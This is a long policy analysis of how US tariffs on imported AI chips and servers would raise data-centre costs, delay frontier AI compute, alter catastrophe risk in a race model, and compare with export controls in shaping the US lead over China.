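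The conditions for tariff relief could matter more than the rate. In August 2025 Trump said that companies which had "committed to build" in the United States would pay nothing, Egypt Independent reported, and Lutnick's version was similar. In December Trump seemed to require a working factory. SK hynix is building a $4 billion plant in Indiana to package the fast memory that AI chips use, but Lee writes that mass production will not begin until the second half of 2029. The company's memory could escape the tariff immediately if a commitment is enough, but if the plant has to be running, SK hynix could pay until after Trump's term ends in January 2029.

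### Estimates of the cost

CSIS calculated that about 54 cents of every dollar spent on data centres go to chips, the share of the cost that a chip tariff could affect. It started with an estimate from the consulting firm McKinsey that servers account for 52% of a data centre's cost and storage for 12%. Chips make up as much as 87% of the value of an AI server and about 80% of the value of storage equipment. CSIS expects the United States to invest $2.7 trillion in data centres by 2030, of which chips would account for about $1.44 trillion.

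CSIS estimates that a 100% tariff on all imported chips and products that contain them would add $1.44 trillion in costs, or 53% of the total investment. That is correct only if data centres import every chip they use. But CSIS also writes that the United States imports 60% of its chips on average and that the tariff would affect this share of data centre chips, which would put the extra cost at about $860 billion. A 25% tariff would add $360 billion (13% of the investment) if every chip is imported and $216 billion (8%) if 60% are. The higher figure may be closer to the truth for AI, because the United States fully manufactures only about a tenth of the chips it needs, according to the January proclamation.

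Exemptions could reduce the cost greatly. CSIS estimates that exempting chips imported on their own, but not the products that contain them, would save only about 20%. Exempting Taiwan would lower the cost of a 100% tariff to $379 billion. That figure would be about half as large if CSIS had applied its own import shares consistently. If the government also exempted every company that invests in American manufacturing, CSIS expects the cost to data centres to be minimal, because Nvidia, TSMC, Google, Amazon and Microsoft have all committed to such investments. Lutnick described a tariff of roughly this kind.

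CCIA went further and estimated how much construction would be lost. It represents technology companies, including some that would pay the tariff, and it also funded the CSIS brief. In October it calculated that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would act as a 15.6% tax on building data centres, which implies that the tariff would apply to about 62% of the construction cost. It concluded that this would put at risk $900 billion of planned US investment between 2027 and 2031, or about $180 billion a year, and 474,000 jobs.

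The $900 billion estimate depends on how CCIA expects companies to react. In June, CCIA assumed in *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) that a 15.6% tax would lead companies to relocate, cancel or delay about 20% of planned building. The October article updates the same model, mainly with larger investment plans and a later period. The 20% figure assumes a strong reaction. Companies that kept their budgets fixed and paid 15.6% more for everything would build 13.5% less, and companies that cut their building by 3% for every 10% rise in cost would build about 5% less.

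CCIA's total also combines outcomes with very different effects on AI. Cancelling a data centre reduces the world's compute, postponing it delays the compute, and building it in another country may still provide the compute on time. All three count as losses for the US economy, which CCIA set out to measure, but someone who hopes a tariff will delay dangerous AI can't treat the whole $900 billion as missing compute.

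The best-known estimates for the whole economy come from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. Its *US Semiconductor Tariffs Could Reduce GDP Growth by $1.4 Trillion* (2025) models a ten-year, 25% tariff on chips. In the model, more expensive chips raise the price of computers and other digital equipment, so businesses buy less of it and become less productive. The economy would lose $1.4 trillion of output over the decade. The government would collect $21 billion from the tariff but lose $186 billion in other taxes. A later version, *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports*, estimates the lost output at $1.6 trillion.

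These estimates are a poor guide to AI data centres. If a 25% tariff raises $21 billion over ten years, the taxed imports are worth only $84 billion in total. The United States imported $143.2 billion of processing units in the first half of 2026 alone, so ITIF seems to have left out most of the chips that arrive inside servers. Its model also describes gradual losses across the economy more than a change in the amount of compute available for AI.

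In August 2025, when Trump proposed a 100% chip tariff, CSIS estimated in *How Tariffs Could Derail the United States’ $3 Trillion AI Buildout* that AI servers could become up to 75% more expensive. It expected the tariffs in place or proposed at the time to add $75 billion to $100 billion to the cost of AI infrastructure over five years, enough to pay for 15 to 20 very large data centres. But companies may not build fewer data centres, because they can raise their budgets instead.

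### Why buyers might pay

The law firm Morgan Lewis wrote in *The Impact of US Tariffs and Trade Policy on Data Centers* (2025) that extra costs might not deter large firms chasing an AI breakthrough, but could be a problem for firms looking for cheaper alternatives. If winning the race is worth as much as it is in Gan's model, a company would rather pay 15% more for a data centre than fall behind.

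If all of the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 went on new American data centres, a 15.6% tax would cost them about $100 billion. They could borrow the money or cut other spending, but a developer that depends on investors might find this harder. CSIS warned that a 100% tariff could price smaller firms out of frontier AI altogether. In Gan's model, the race is slower with fewer labs, so a tariff that drove out smaller firms could slow frontier AI development even if the largest companies bought as many chips as before.

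CCIA's trade figures can be read as evidence that buyers tolerate high prices. Between 2019 and 2025, the number of processing units that the United States imported from Mexico fell by 9%, while their average value rose to three and a half times its 2019 level. CCIA concludes that servers have become more expensive and that a tariff would make this worse. But American companies kept buying them, and total spending on these imports more than tripled. The comparison is imperfect because part of the increase in value reflects greater computing power per machine. An AI server in 2025 does far more work than an ordinary server did in 2019.

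Uncertainty about tariffs might discourage building even before anyone pays them, since a company that starts a data centre now will buy equipment for it over several years. In April 2025 an analyst told Fortune that uncertainty about the rules would probably freeze most investment in AI data centres for a while. The administration exempted many electronics days later, so a long period of uncertainty never tested that prediction. The uncertainty in 2026 has lasted longer, with the data centre exemption under review since the summer, yet CCIA wrote in October that the planned buildout had grown significantly since June. Companies may have expected the exemption to survive, or they may have wanted to import as much as possible before it ended.

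### Why sellers might pay

A seller can absorb a tariff if its profit is large enough. Suppose a server that sells for $1 million costs $400,000 to produce, and the suppliers share the remaining $600,000 as profit. If a 25% tariff leads them to cut the price to $800,000, they still make $400,000 on every server, so they have good reason to keep producing as many as before. The tariff would then transfer money from the suppliers to the US government without reducing compute.

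Suppliers could not absorb tariffs at the rates that Trump mentioned in December. Even if they gave up all their profit and sold the server for $400,000, a 300% tariff would raise its US price to $1.6 million. A company facing that price would look for a supplier with an exemption or build its data centre in another country.

Suppliers have less reason to lower their prices during a shortage, because another customer will take the server at full price. CCIA argues that supplies of important inputs can't keep up with demand, and that a tariff would therefore raise costs and slow the buildout. It may be right about costs, but a shortage should also make a tariff have less effect on the amount of compute. If buyers want 1,300 servers and factories can make only 1,000, a tariff that reduces orders to 1,100 shortens the queue, but the factories still sell all 1,000. A shortage of electricity has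 a similar effect. A company with enough power for only 1,000 servers can't use more, so a tariff doesn't reduce its compute unless it makes the company want fewer than 1,000.

A simple example shows how much depends on whether factories can change their output. Suppose they sell 1,000 servers a year for $1 million each, 750 of them to the United States. American buyers always spend $750 million in total and other buyers $250 million, whatever the price. The United States then introduces a 25% tariff:

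| | Before the tariff | Factories cut output and keep their price | Factories keep output and cut their price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers receive per server | $1 million | $1 million | $850,000 |
| American buyers pay per server | $1 million | $1.25 million | $1.06 million |
| Servers in the United States | 750 | 600 | 706 |
| Servers elsewhere | 250 | 250 | 294 |
| Servers in the world | 1,000 | 850 | 1,000 |

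If factories keep producing 1,000 servers, the sellers bear most of the tariff and the United States loses only 6% of its servers. Those 44 servers go to other countries, which benefit from the lower price. If factories cut output instead, American buyers bear the whole tariff, the United States loses 20% of its servers, and other countries gain nothing.

Over a year or two, the fixed-output case probably fits advanced chips better, since a new factory takes years to build and an idle one earns nothing. Over a longer period, lower profits could discourage TSMC and the memory makers from adding capacity, leaving the world with less compute than it would have without the tariff. There is little direct evidence on who would bear a broad tariff on AI chips, because few companies have had to pay one.

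### Buying American

Buyers could also avoid the tariff by using American-made chips, as the administration wants, but they can't switch quickly. CSIS reports that a US chip factory takes more than three years on average to go from permits to first production, about a year and a half longer than one in Taiwan. If current plans succeed, the United States could make almost 30% of the world's advanced logic chips by 2032. Until then, most of the buildout will depend on imports.

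Chips also cost more to make in the United States. Morris Chang, the founder of TSMC, has said that production at its Arizona plant costs 50% more than in Taiwan. A 25% tariff could still outweigh this difference, because it would apply to the price of a whole server, while the 50% applies only to the cost of producing the chips. If the chips in a $1 million server cost $100,000 to produce in Taiwan, they would cost $150,000 in Arizona. A 25% tariff on the server would be $250,000. Paying the extra $50,000 to avoid the tariff would be worthwhile, provided that a factory in the United States could also assemble the server. A lasting tariff could therefore move production to the United States, but the new factories would come too late to help anyone who needs compute in 2027.

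### Moving the data centre

Servers installed abroad escape the tariff. Stan points out that a tariff on AI chips alone would be painful, but one on whole servers would change where it makes sense to build data centers. An American developer can train a model in Malaysia or the Gulf and offer it to American customers over the internet. The company still needs land, electricity and a government it trusts, and US export controls may limit which chips it can send there. But a tariff gives a company with a suitable site abroad a reason to use it.

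The effect on compute therefore has to be measured separately for the United States, the company and the world. Suppose a company cancels plans for 100,000 AI chips in Texas and installs 90,000 in Malaysia instead. The United States has 100,000 fewer chips than it would have had, but the world has only 10,000 fewer, and the company still has 90% of the compute it wanted for its next model.

If the company instead decides not to buy the 100,000 chips and the chip maker sells them to developers in other countries, the world has as much compute as before and the American company has 100,000 fewer chips. This would slow the company, but not necessarily AI development as a whole. It could make the race closer if the buyers are competitors. The tariff reduces the amount of compute in the world only if the factories make fewer chips or nobody else wants them.

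## How far dearer chips delay AI

A developer uses compute to improve its models in three ways. It trains new models, and larger training runs generally produce stronger ones. It runs experiments to find out which changes to a model's design or training help. It runs AI agents that write code and do a growing share of the research. A developer with fewer chips has to do less of at least one of these, or divert chips from serving its customers.

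If a 25% tariff raised the cost of data centres by 15.6%, as CCIA estimates, a developer with a fixed budget would get 13.5% less compute. This would probably delay AI by a few weeks. A delay of years would require compute to grow more slowly year after year.

The training run that produces a finished model uses a small part of a developer's research compute. In one calculation in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that training takes a tenth and experiments take the rest. A shortage of chips may therefore affect the search for better methods more than it affects the size of the next model.

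### Better algorithms

Developers can make up for missing chips with better algorithms, meaning methods that get more capability from the same compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated how fast these methods improve in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one scale of capability, on which the best models gained 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. To separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms, they compared larger and smaller models within three generations of Meta's Llama, since Meta used the same methods throughout each generation.

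The training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year, according to one estimate. At that rate, the best models would still gain about 0.3 units of capability a year if training runs stopped growing, more than half the actual rate. But the estimate is very uncertain. The yearly improvement ranged from almost nothing to fiftyfold, depending on which Llama generation was used. Whitfill and colleagues, using a different measure of capability, put it at about 3.5-fold.

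Anthropic's recent models also suggest that algorithms matter a lot. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He credited rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, added that progress may speed up further as AI does more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). But Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, as the LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*.

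If algorithms improved at the same speed however few chips a company had, a tariff would have very little effect. But Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and the reason is that someone has to test new ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, explains that researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work, while compute without researchers has nothing worth running. He uses an equation from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

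software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

A chip shortage slows software progress more when AI does more of the research, because it also limits how many AI agents a company can run. With 13.5% less research compute and the same labour, progress would be about 6% slower. If AI agents did all the labour, and the company had to run 13.5% fewer of them as well, progress would be 13.5% slower.

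Some algorithms also need a lot of compute before they are worth using. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of a model at a time. The design might make a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and one 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. A company whose training runs stopped growing would therefore gain less from its discoveries than past rates suggest. A 13.5% cut in compute would barely change how much these algorithms help.

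### The delay from a tariff

As an illustration rather than a forecast, suppose a 25% tariff raises the cost of compute by 15.6%, buyers bear the whole increase and their budgets stay the same. A company then gets 13.5% less compute for its money. If compute doubles every six months, it grows by 15.6% in about 1.3 months, so the company reaches every later level of compute about 1.3 months late. If the cost increase is proportional to the tariff, a 100% tariff raises the cost by 62.4%, and the company gets 38% less compute and is about 4.2 months late.

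Gan's assumption of a six-month doubling is close to what the leading companies are doing. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Josh You found that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Spending that grows fourfold a year doubles every six months. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year, and at that rate the delay would be 1.6 months instead of 1.3. Compute may grow somewhat faster than spending because newer chips do more work per dollar.

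The delay would also take time to build up, since a tariff does not remove chips a company already has. If a company's compute doubles every six months, three quarters of what it has after a year is new. If it had bought 13.5% less during that year, its total would be about 10% lower.

A 1.3-month delay in compute could delay AI by less, depending on how much algorithmic progress relies on compute. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, training a model with 13.5% less compute lowers its capability by about 0.024 units, which the frontier gains in roughly two weeks. If algorithms kept improving as fast as before, that would be the whole delay. If finding better algorithms depends entirely on compute for experiments, as Whitfill and colleagues assume in their main model, algorithms also gradually fall behind and the delay approaches 1.3 months.

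Gan gives a formula for the length of the takeoff period:

e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

Here T₀ is the length of the period when labs put a share x₀ of their compute into capability research, and T is its length when that share is x. Gan sets ε at 0.5, so a lab needs four times the compute to double its pace at a given level of capability. The rate γ is set so that research capacity doubles every year, which makes e^(γT) equal to 2^(T/12) when T is in months.

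The model uses the research share multiplied by total compute, so losing 13.5% of the compute has the same effect as cutting the share by 13.5%. The ratio x₀/x is therefore 1.156, and its square root is 1.075. With T₀ at 18 months, the last bracket is 1.83, the right-hand side is 2.97, and T is 18.8 months. With the 100% tariff, T is 20.8 months. Even if labs halved their research compute, T would rise only to 22.1 months.

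The takeoff period grows by 0.8 months instead of 1.3 because labs continue their research, though more slowly, while their compute catches up. Adding the two delays together would overstate the total. If an earlier tariff had postponed the start of the takeoff period by 1.3 months, labs would begin it with as much compute as they would have had at the original start, so the period would still take 18 months.

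These calculations assume that labs keep putting half of their compute into research. Gan's labs gain nothing from serving customers, so if they could choose again, they would shift compute from customers to research. Raising the research share from 50% to about 58% would let them finish in 18 months despite the 25% tariff. With the 100% tariff, they would need a share of about 81%. Real companies couldn't go that far because they need revenue from customers. But a company that believes it is in a race has good reason to protect its research, so its customers might notice a chip shortage long before its researchers do.

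### What would make the delay longer or shorter

The next table changes one assumption at a time in the simple calculation of how late a company reaches a given level of compute.

| | 25% tariff | 100% tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budgets, buyers bear the full cost, compute doubles every six months | 1.3 months | 4.2 months |
| Buyers' costs rise only half as much | 0.7 months | 2.4 months |
| Demand falls twice as steeply | 2.5 months | 8.4 months |
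| Compute doubles only once a year | 2.5 months | 8.4 months |
| Budgets also fall by half | 7.3 months | 10.2 months |

With a fixed budget, purchases fall in proportion to the rise in price. They fall further if higher prices also lead companies to spend less in total. In the third row, the 25% tariff leads companies to buy 25% less compute instead of 13.5% less. A developer that depends on investors might react this way. CCIA assumes that companies would relocate, cancel or delay a fifth of their building. If all of that compute were lost, the delay would be 1.9 months.

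The last row is closest to what the LessWrong commenter feared in April 2025, when lenders seemed likely to suffer along with everyone else. Losing half of its budget would set a company back by six months even without a tariff, and the tariff would add only 1.3 months. If a recession stopped the growth of compute for a year, every later level of compute would arrive a year late. A tariff could therefore cause a long delay by setting off a financial crisis, but higher chip prices would account for little of that delay.

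### Slower growth

In all of these cases the company falls behind once and then grows as fast as before, so a delay of 1.3 months is still 1.3 months five years later. If a tariff instead lengthened the doubling time of the company's compute from six months to seven, the delay would grow. The compute it would have had in 18 months would arrive three months late, and what it would have had in five years would arrive ten months late.

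Whitfill and colleagues studied this second kind of slowdown. They measure progress by a model's time horizon, a metric developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI. It is the length of software tasks, in human working time, that the model completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithms improve as developers run more experiments, but each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Algorithmic progress therefore settles at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. If training compute and experimental compute grow together, halving their growth rate also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a time horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every fourteen.

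They then used OpenAI's forecast of its compute spending, in which growth slows after about 2028. Models that complete month-long tasks half of the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Models that do so 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than if the earlier trend had continued. The 80% milestone is delayed more because more of the work towards it falls in the years of slower growth.

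As a check, Whitfill and colleagues looked at the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models and found that time horizons rose with training compute roughly as their theory requires. They do not consider this decisive, because it covers only two families of models. They also found some sign that extra compute brings smaller gains at the top end. If so, a slowdown would cause a longer delay, because developers would need more compute for each gain. The ability to do week-long tasks would then be delayed by seven years instead of two.

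Their main model leaves out researchers. Adding human staff made little difference, as halving the growth of compute then slowed the time horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI systems that do research are a bigger problem for the forecast, because the model assumes AI won't speed up its own development so much that chips stop being the limit. That assumption is harder to defend now. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from a METR investigation that Anthropic's progress is already at least twice as fast as it was before AI contributed much to the research. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because more productive researchers give a company a reason to buy more compute for experiments, and that compute also speeds up the work. If he is right, chips still limit progress more than METR's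 figure suggests.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which presented its time-horizon measure, METR expects limits on compute to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, with more investment in algorithms making up part of the loss.

The multi-year delays in these forecasts are relevant to tariffs only if a tariff lowers the growth rate. It might, if companies paid for new chips entirely out of what their existing chips earned. If a company's chips earn enough in six months to buy an equal number of new ones, its compute doubles in that time. With the 15.6% price increase, the company can buy only 86.5% as many, so its compute grows by 86.5% in six months and takes 6.7 months to double. After five years the company is 6.7 months behind instead of 1.3. Growth would also slow if lower profits led chip makers to build fewer factories. For now, though, spending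 on AI depends heavily on what investors expect to earn, so a tariff would have to change those expectations to have much effect on growth.

### Whether a delay makes AI safer

In Gan's model, delay reduces risk only because safety research makes steady progress, though people who favor delay usually assume that later is safer. With Gan's numbers, a month of research cuts the remaining danger by about 8%, which outweighs the extra month of exposure to existing systems. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would increase the risk at every speed.

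If racing labs keep their research share at 50%, extending the takeoff period from 18 to 18.8 months lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%. The 100% tariff lowers it to about 69%. These reductions would be worthwhile if the danger were really that high, but they are small compared with the reduction from a joint limit, under which Gan calculates a 6% probability of catastrophe.

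Even the small gain from a 25% tariff might disappear, because the tariff also makes safety research more expensive. In Gan's model, safety research depends on the share of compute that labs give it, so it does not slow when their total compute shrinks. Suppose instead that a 13.5% cut in safety compute slows labs' learning as much as a 13.5% cut in the safety share would. Labs would then learn about 3.5% more slowly, and after the 18.8 months they would know what they would otherwise have known after 18.2. This small gain in knowledge would roughly offset the additional exposure, leaving the risk at about 75%. A government that wanted the delay to improve safety could spend some of the tariff revenue on compute for safety researchers.

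The timing of the delay also matters. Gan places three quarters of the danger in the second half of the capability scale, which racing labs cross in about the last three months. The 25% tariff would postpone the halfway point by about three weeks but lengthen the second half by only two or three days. Gan assumes that safety researchers learn equally fast throughout. If they learn much faster once they can study the most dangerous systems, or get help from them, most of the time a tariff adds comes too early to be of much use.

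Governments, courts and outside evaluators could also use the extra time. Five or six weeks might let evaluators finish testing a model that a company would otherwise have already released, but few legislatures could write and pass a law that quickly. The four months from a 100% tariff would be more useful. In either case, officials would have trouble noticing the extra time, because nobody can observe when a model would have appeared without the tariff. With a pause that had announced start and end dates, people would at least know how long they had to act.

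A chip tariff may delay AI in the United States without delaying it elsewhere. If a foreign developer that pays no tariff would have reached a dangerous capability three months after the American leader, even a very high tariff would delay the first appearance of that capability by at most three months. The delay could be somewhat longer if the foreign developer relies on copying American models, because it would then slow down too.

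Chips that Americans do not buy can also accumulate in other countries' data centres. Suppose a very high tariff holds an American company's compute at half its normal level for a year and then ends. If enough chips are available to rent abroad, the company can double its compute within weeks and recover six months of lost growth. Its AI would then advance quickly through several levels of capability, and safety researchers would have little time to study each one.

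Better algorithms make such a rebound stronger, but most of them would have appeared without the tariff. The tariff adds danger through the methods that developers find because chips are scarce. Scarcity gives them a reason to look for ways to save compute, as Chinese companies have done, but leaves them less compute for testing what they find. If the search succeeds anyway, developers will still have the more efficient methods when chips become plentiful again, and could end up further ahead than they would have been without the tariff. More efficient methods would also make it easier to build dangerous AI in small data centres that nobody monitors, a risk that backslashN already sees in Anthropic's low training figures. After a 25% tariff the rebound would probably be small, since a company only 1.3 months behind has little to catch up on.

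## How tariffs and export controls change the US lead over China

A US chip tariff slows American AI developers, who are ahead, while an export control slows Chinese developers. Suppose Chinese models are eight months behind American ones, American companies would otherwise reach some new capability a year from now, and a new export control would delay Chinese developers by three months. On the assumptions used earlier, a 25% tariff would delay the American companies by about 1.3 months.

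| | United States reaches the capability | China reaches it | US lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new measure | month 12 | month 20 | 8 months |
| 25% tariff | month 13.3 | month 20 | 6.7 months |
| 25% tariff, with half of the delay passed on to China | month 13.3 | month 20.7 | 7.4 months |
| Export control | month 12 | month 23 | 11 months |
| Tariff and export control | month 13.3 | month 23 | 9.7 months |

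In the third row, Chinese developers learn partly from American models, so slower progress at the American frontier slows them too. Of the two policies, only the tariff delays the capability, but it doesn't widen the US lead as the export control does. A government that used both could delay the capability and widen the lead, which is roughly what Zvi wants.

The tariff matters more if the US lead is shorter. It would erase more than 40% of a three-month lead. With that lead, a 100% tariff would delay the US by 4.2 months and put China about five weeks ahead, if Chinese developers could keep up their pace without a leader to learn from.

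### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of the US lead in 2026 range from about one month to almost a year. On Epoch AI's capability scale, which combines many tests, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The gap stayed between four and fourteen months.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). The blogger scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) compared K3 with older American models on two broader scales and concluded that China had not caught up. The UK's AI Security Institute looked only at hacking skills and found that the gap for open-weight models had narrowed from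 the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025 (Clark, *Import AI 465*, 2026).

| Source | What it compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on tests that CAISI chose | 8 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, on tests that DeepSeek chose | 2 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, on an index of everyday usefulness | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, on Epoch AI's scale | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Clark | Two Chinese open-weight models, on hacking | 4 to 7 |
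| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, on a common index, at release in November | 2.1 |

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement, because a model can match the frontier at making web pages and still be far behind at hacking, which governments care about more. Developers publish the results that make their models look good, and can train for tests whose questions are public. Moonshot's 35 published results for K3 included no tests of hacking, biology or serious mathematics. *How far behind are open models?* found that open-weight models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. A week after K3 came out, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind at hacking. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best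 American models.

Bloomberg Intelligence put the AI gap between the US and China at 6% in June, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. These percentages compare test scores, so they don't measure how far ahead the US is in time. A 3% gap might take two weeks to close if scores are rising fast, or a year if they have nearly stopped rising.

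Most of these estimates measure how long ago an American model was as good as the best Chinese model is now. Forecasts of how long China will take to catch up can give a different answer. scaling01 expected Moonshot to need 8.6 months to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, although Moonshot's K3 was only about five months behind by the first measure. The forecast gap is longer because Mythos was a larger jump than usual.

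Mythos also shows that the measured US lead depends on whether it is counted from a model's internal use or its public release. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos from 24 February 2026, and selected partners from 7 April. The public got a model of about the same ability, Fable 5, in June. The overall Chinese trend suggested that China would reach this level in March 2027, about 12 months after Anthropic's staff had it but only 9 months after the public did. China may have reached it sooner, since Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on Raschka's index in November was higher than any public proprietary model had achieved before September, which would include Fable 5.

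Release dates can make the US lead look smaller or larger than it is. American companies may test their models for longer before release, which scaling01 thinks could make the true gap a month longer than the dates suggest. But Chinese companies now seem to be keeping some of their best models private, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China. If so, comparisons that use only open-weight models make China look further behind than it is.

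The best public Chinese models are probably two to eight months behind the best public American ones, depending on the task, and further behind the models American companies use internally. The gap may grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

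### How far behind China is in compute

The American advantage in chips is much larger. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites a study's projection that the United States will have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector if Washington tightens export controls. Alexander estimated the ratio at ten to one. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and campaigns for stricter controls, so it has an interest in these figures. The Huawei comparison leaves out the foreign chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent.

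A simple calculation shows how a tenfold advantage in compute can shrink to a lead of months. Suppose the two countries know the same methods and their compute grows equally fast. The follower then reaches the leader's present capability when growth has made up for the difference:

lead in years = ln R / ln G

R is the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's. G is the factor by which a developer's effective compute grows in a year, from both more chips and better algorithms. If more chips multiply effective compute by four and better algorithms multiply it by six, as in Ho and colleagues' estimate, G is 24. A tenfold compute advantage (R = 10) then gives a lead of 8.7 months. If training runs stopped growing and only algorithms improved, G would be 6 and the same advantage would give a lead of 15 months.

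With G at 24, a 25% tariff that cuts American compute by 13.5% lowers the ratio from 10 to 8.65 and the lead from 8.7 months to 8.1. The loss is smaller than 1.3 months because this formula assumes that a chip shortage does not slow the search for better algorithms. An export control that halves Chinese compute raises the ratio to 20 and the lead to 11.3 months. On these assumptions, the control adds almost five times as much to the lead as the tariff takes away.

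### The controls from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the Biden administration barred sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment needed to make them. Nvidia designed weaker chips that fell just under the limits. The government tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia responded with the H20. In December 2024 the government also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

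In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have sorted countries into tiers, set different licence requirements for AI chips in each tier, and controlled exports of some trained models. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally withdrew most of the rule only in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

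The administration also halted Nvidia's sales of the H20 chip to China in April 2025, then allowed them again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025 it began approving licences for the H200, a much more powerful chip. Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, pressed his staff to approve these sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

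Few of the chips arrived, partly because Beijing was reluctant to take them. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) explains that requiring the chips to pass through the United States for testing raised Chinese fears of tampering and hidden backdoors. It adds that accepting the testing and Washington's share of the revenue could look like accepting American authority over supply chains. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

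ByteDance and Tencent received their first H200s in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside mainland China. In November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026) revealed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips to China and that the US government had approved more than 879,000. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) noted that US records list the approved chips as "Approved, not shipped". The number of approvals is therefore a poor guide to how much compute China gained.

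The newest rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, covers chips outside China. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides companies headquartered in China with compute equivalent to about 760 H200s or more. Data centres that already provide that much have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, though it generally exempts American companies that use the chips there themselves. An American developer could therefore still avoid a tariff by building data centres in Malaysia.

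### Ways around the controls

Smugglers buy chips through companies in other countries and send them on to China. According to Anthropic, American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At $30,000 a chip, that would be about 100,000 chips, the same number as ByteDance's H200 allowance.

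Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries and use them over the internet. Until a new rule in November 2026, US export controls covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. According to Anthropic, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models on rented chips in Southeast Asia. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, reported that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days before the new rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. Megaspeed, based in Singapore, rents out computing power to Chinese companies and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

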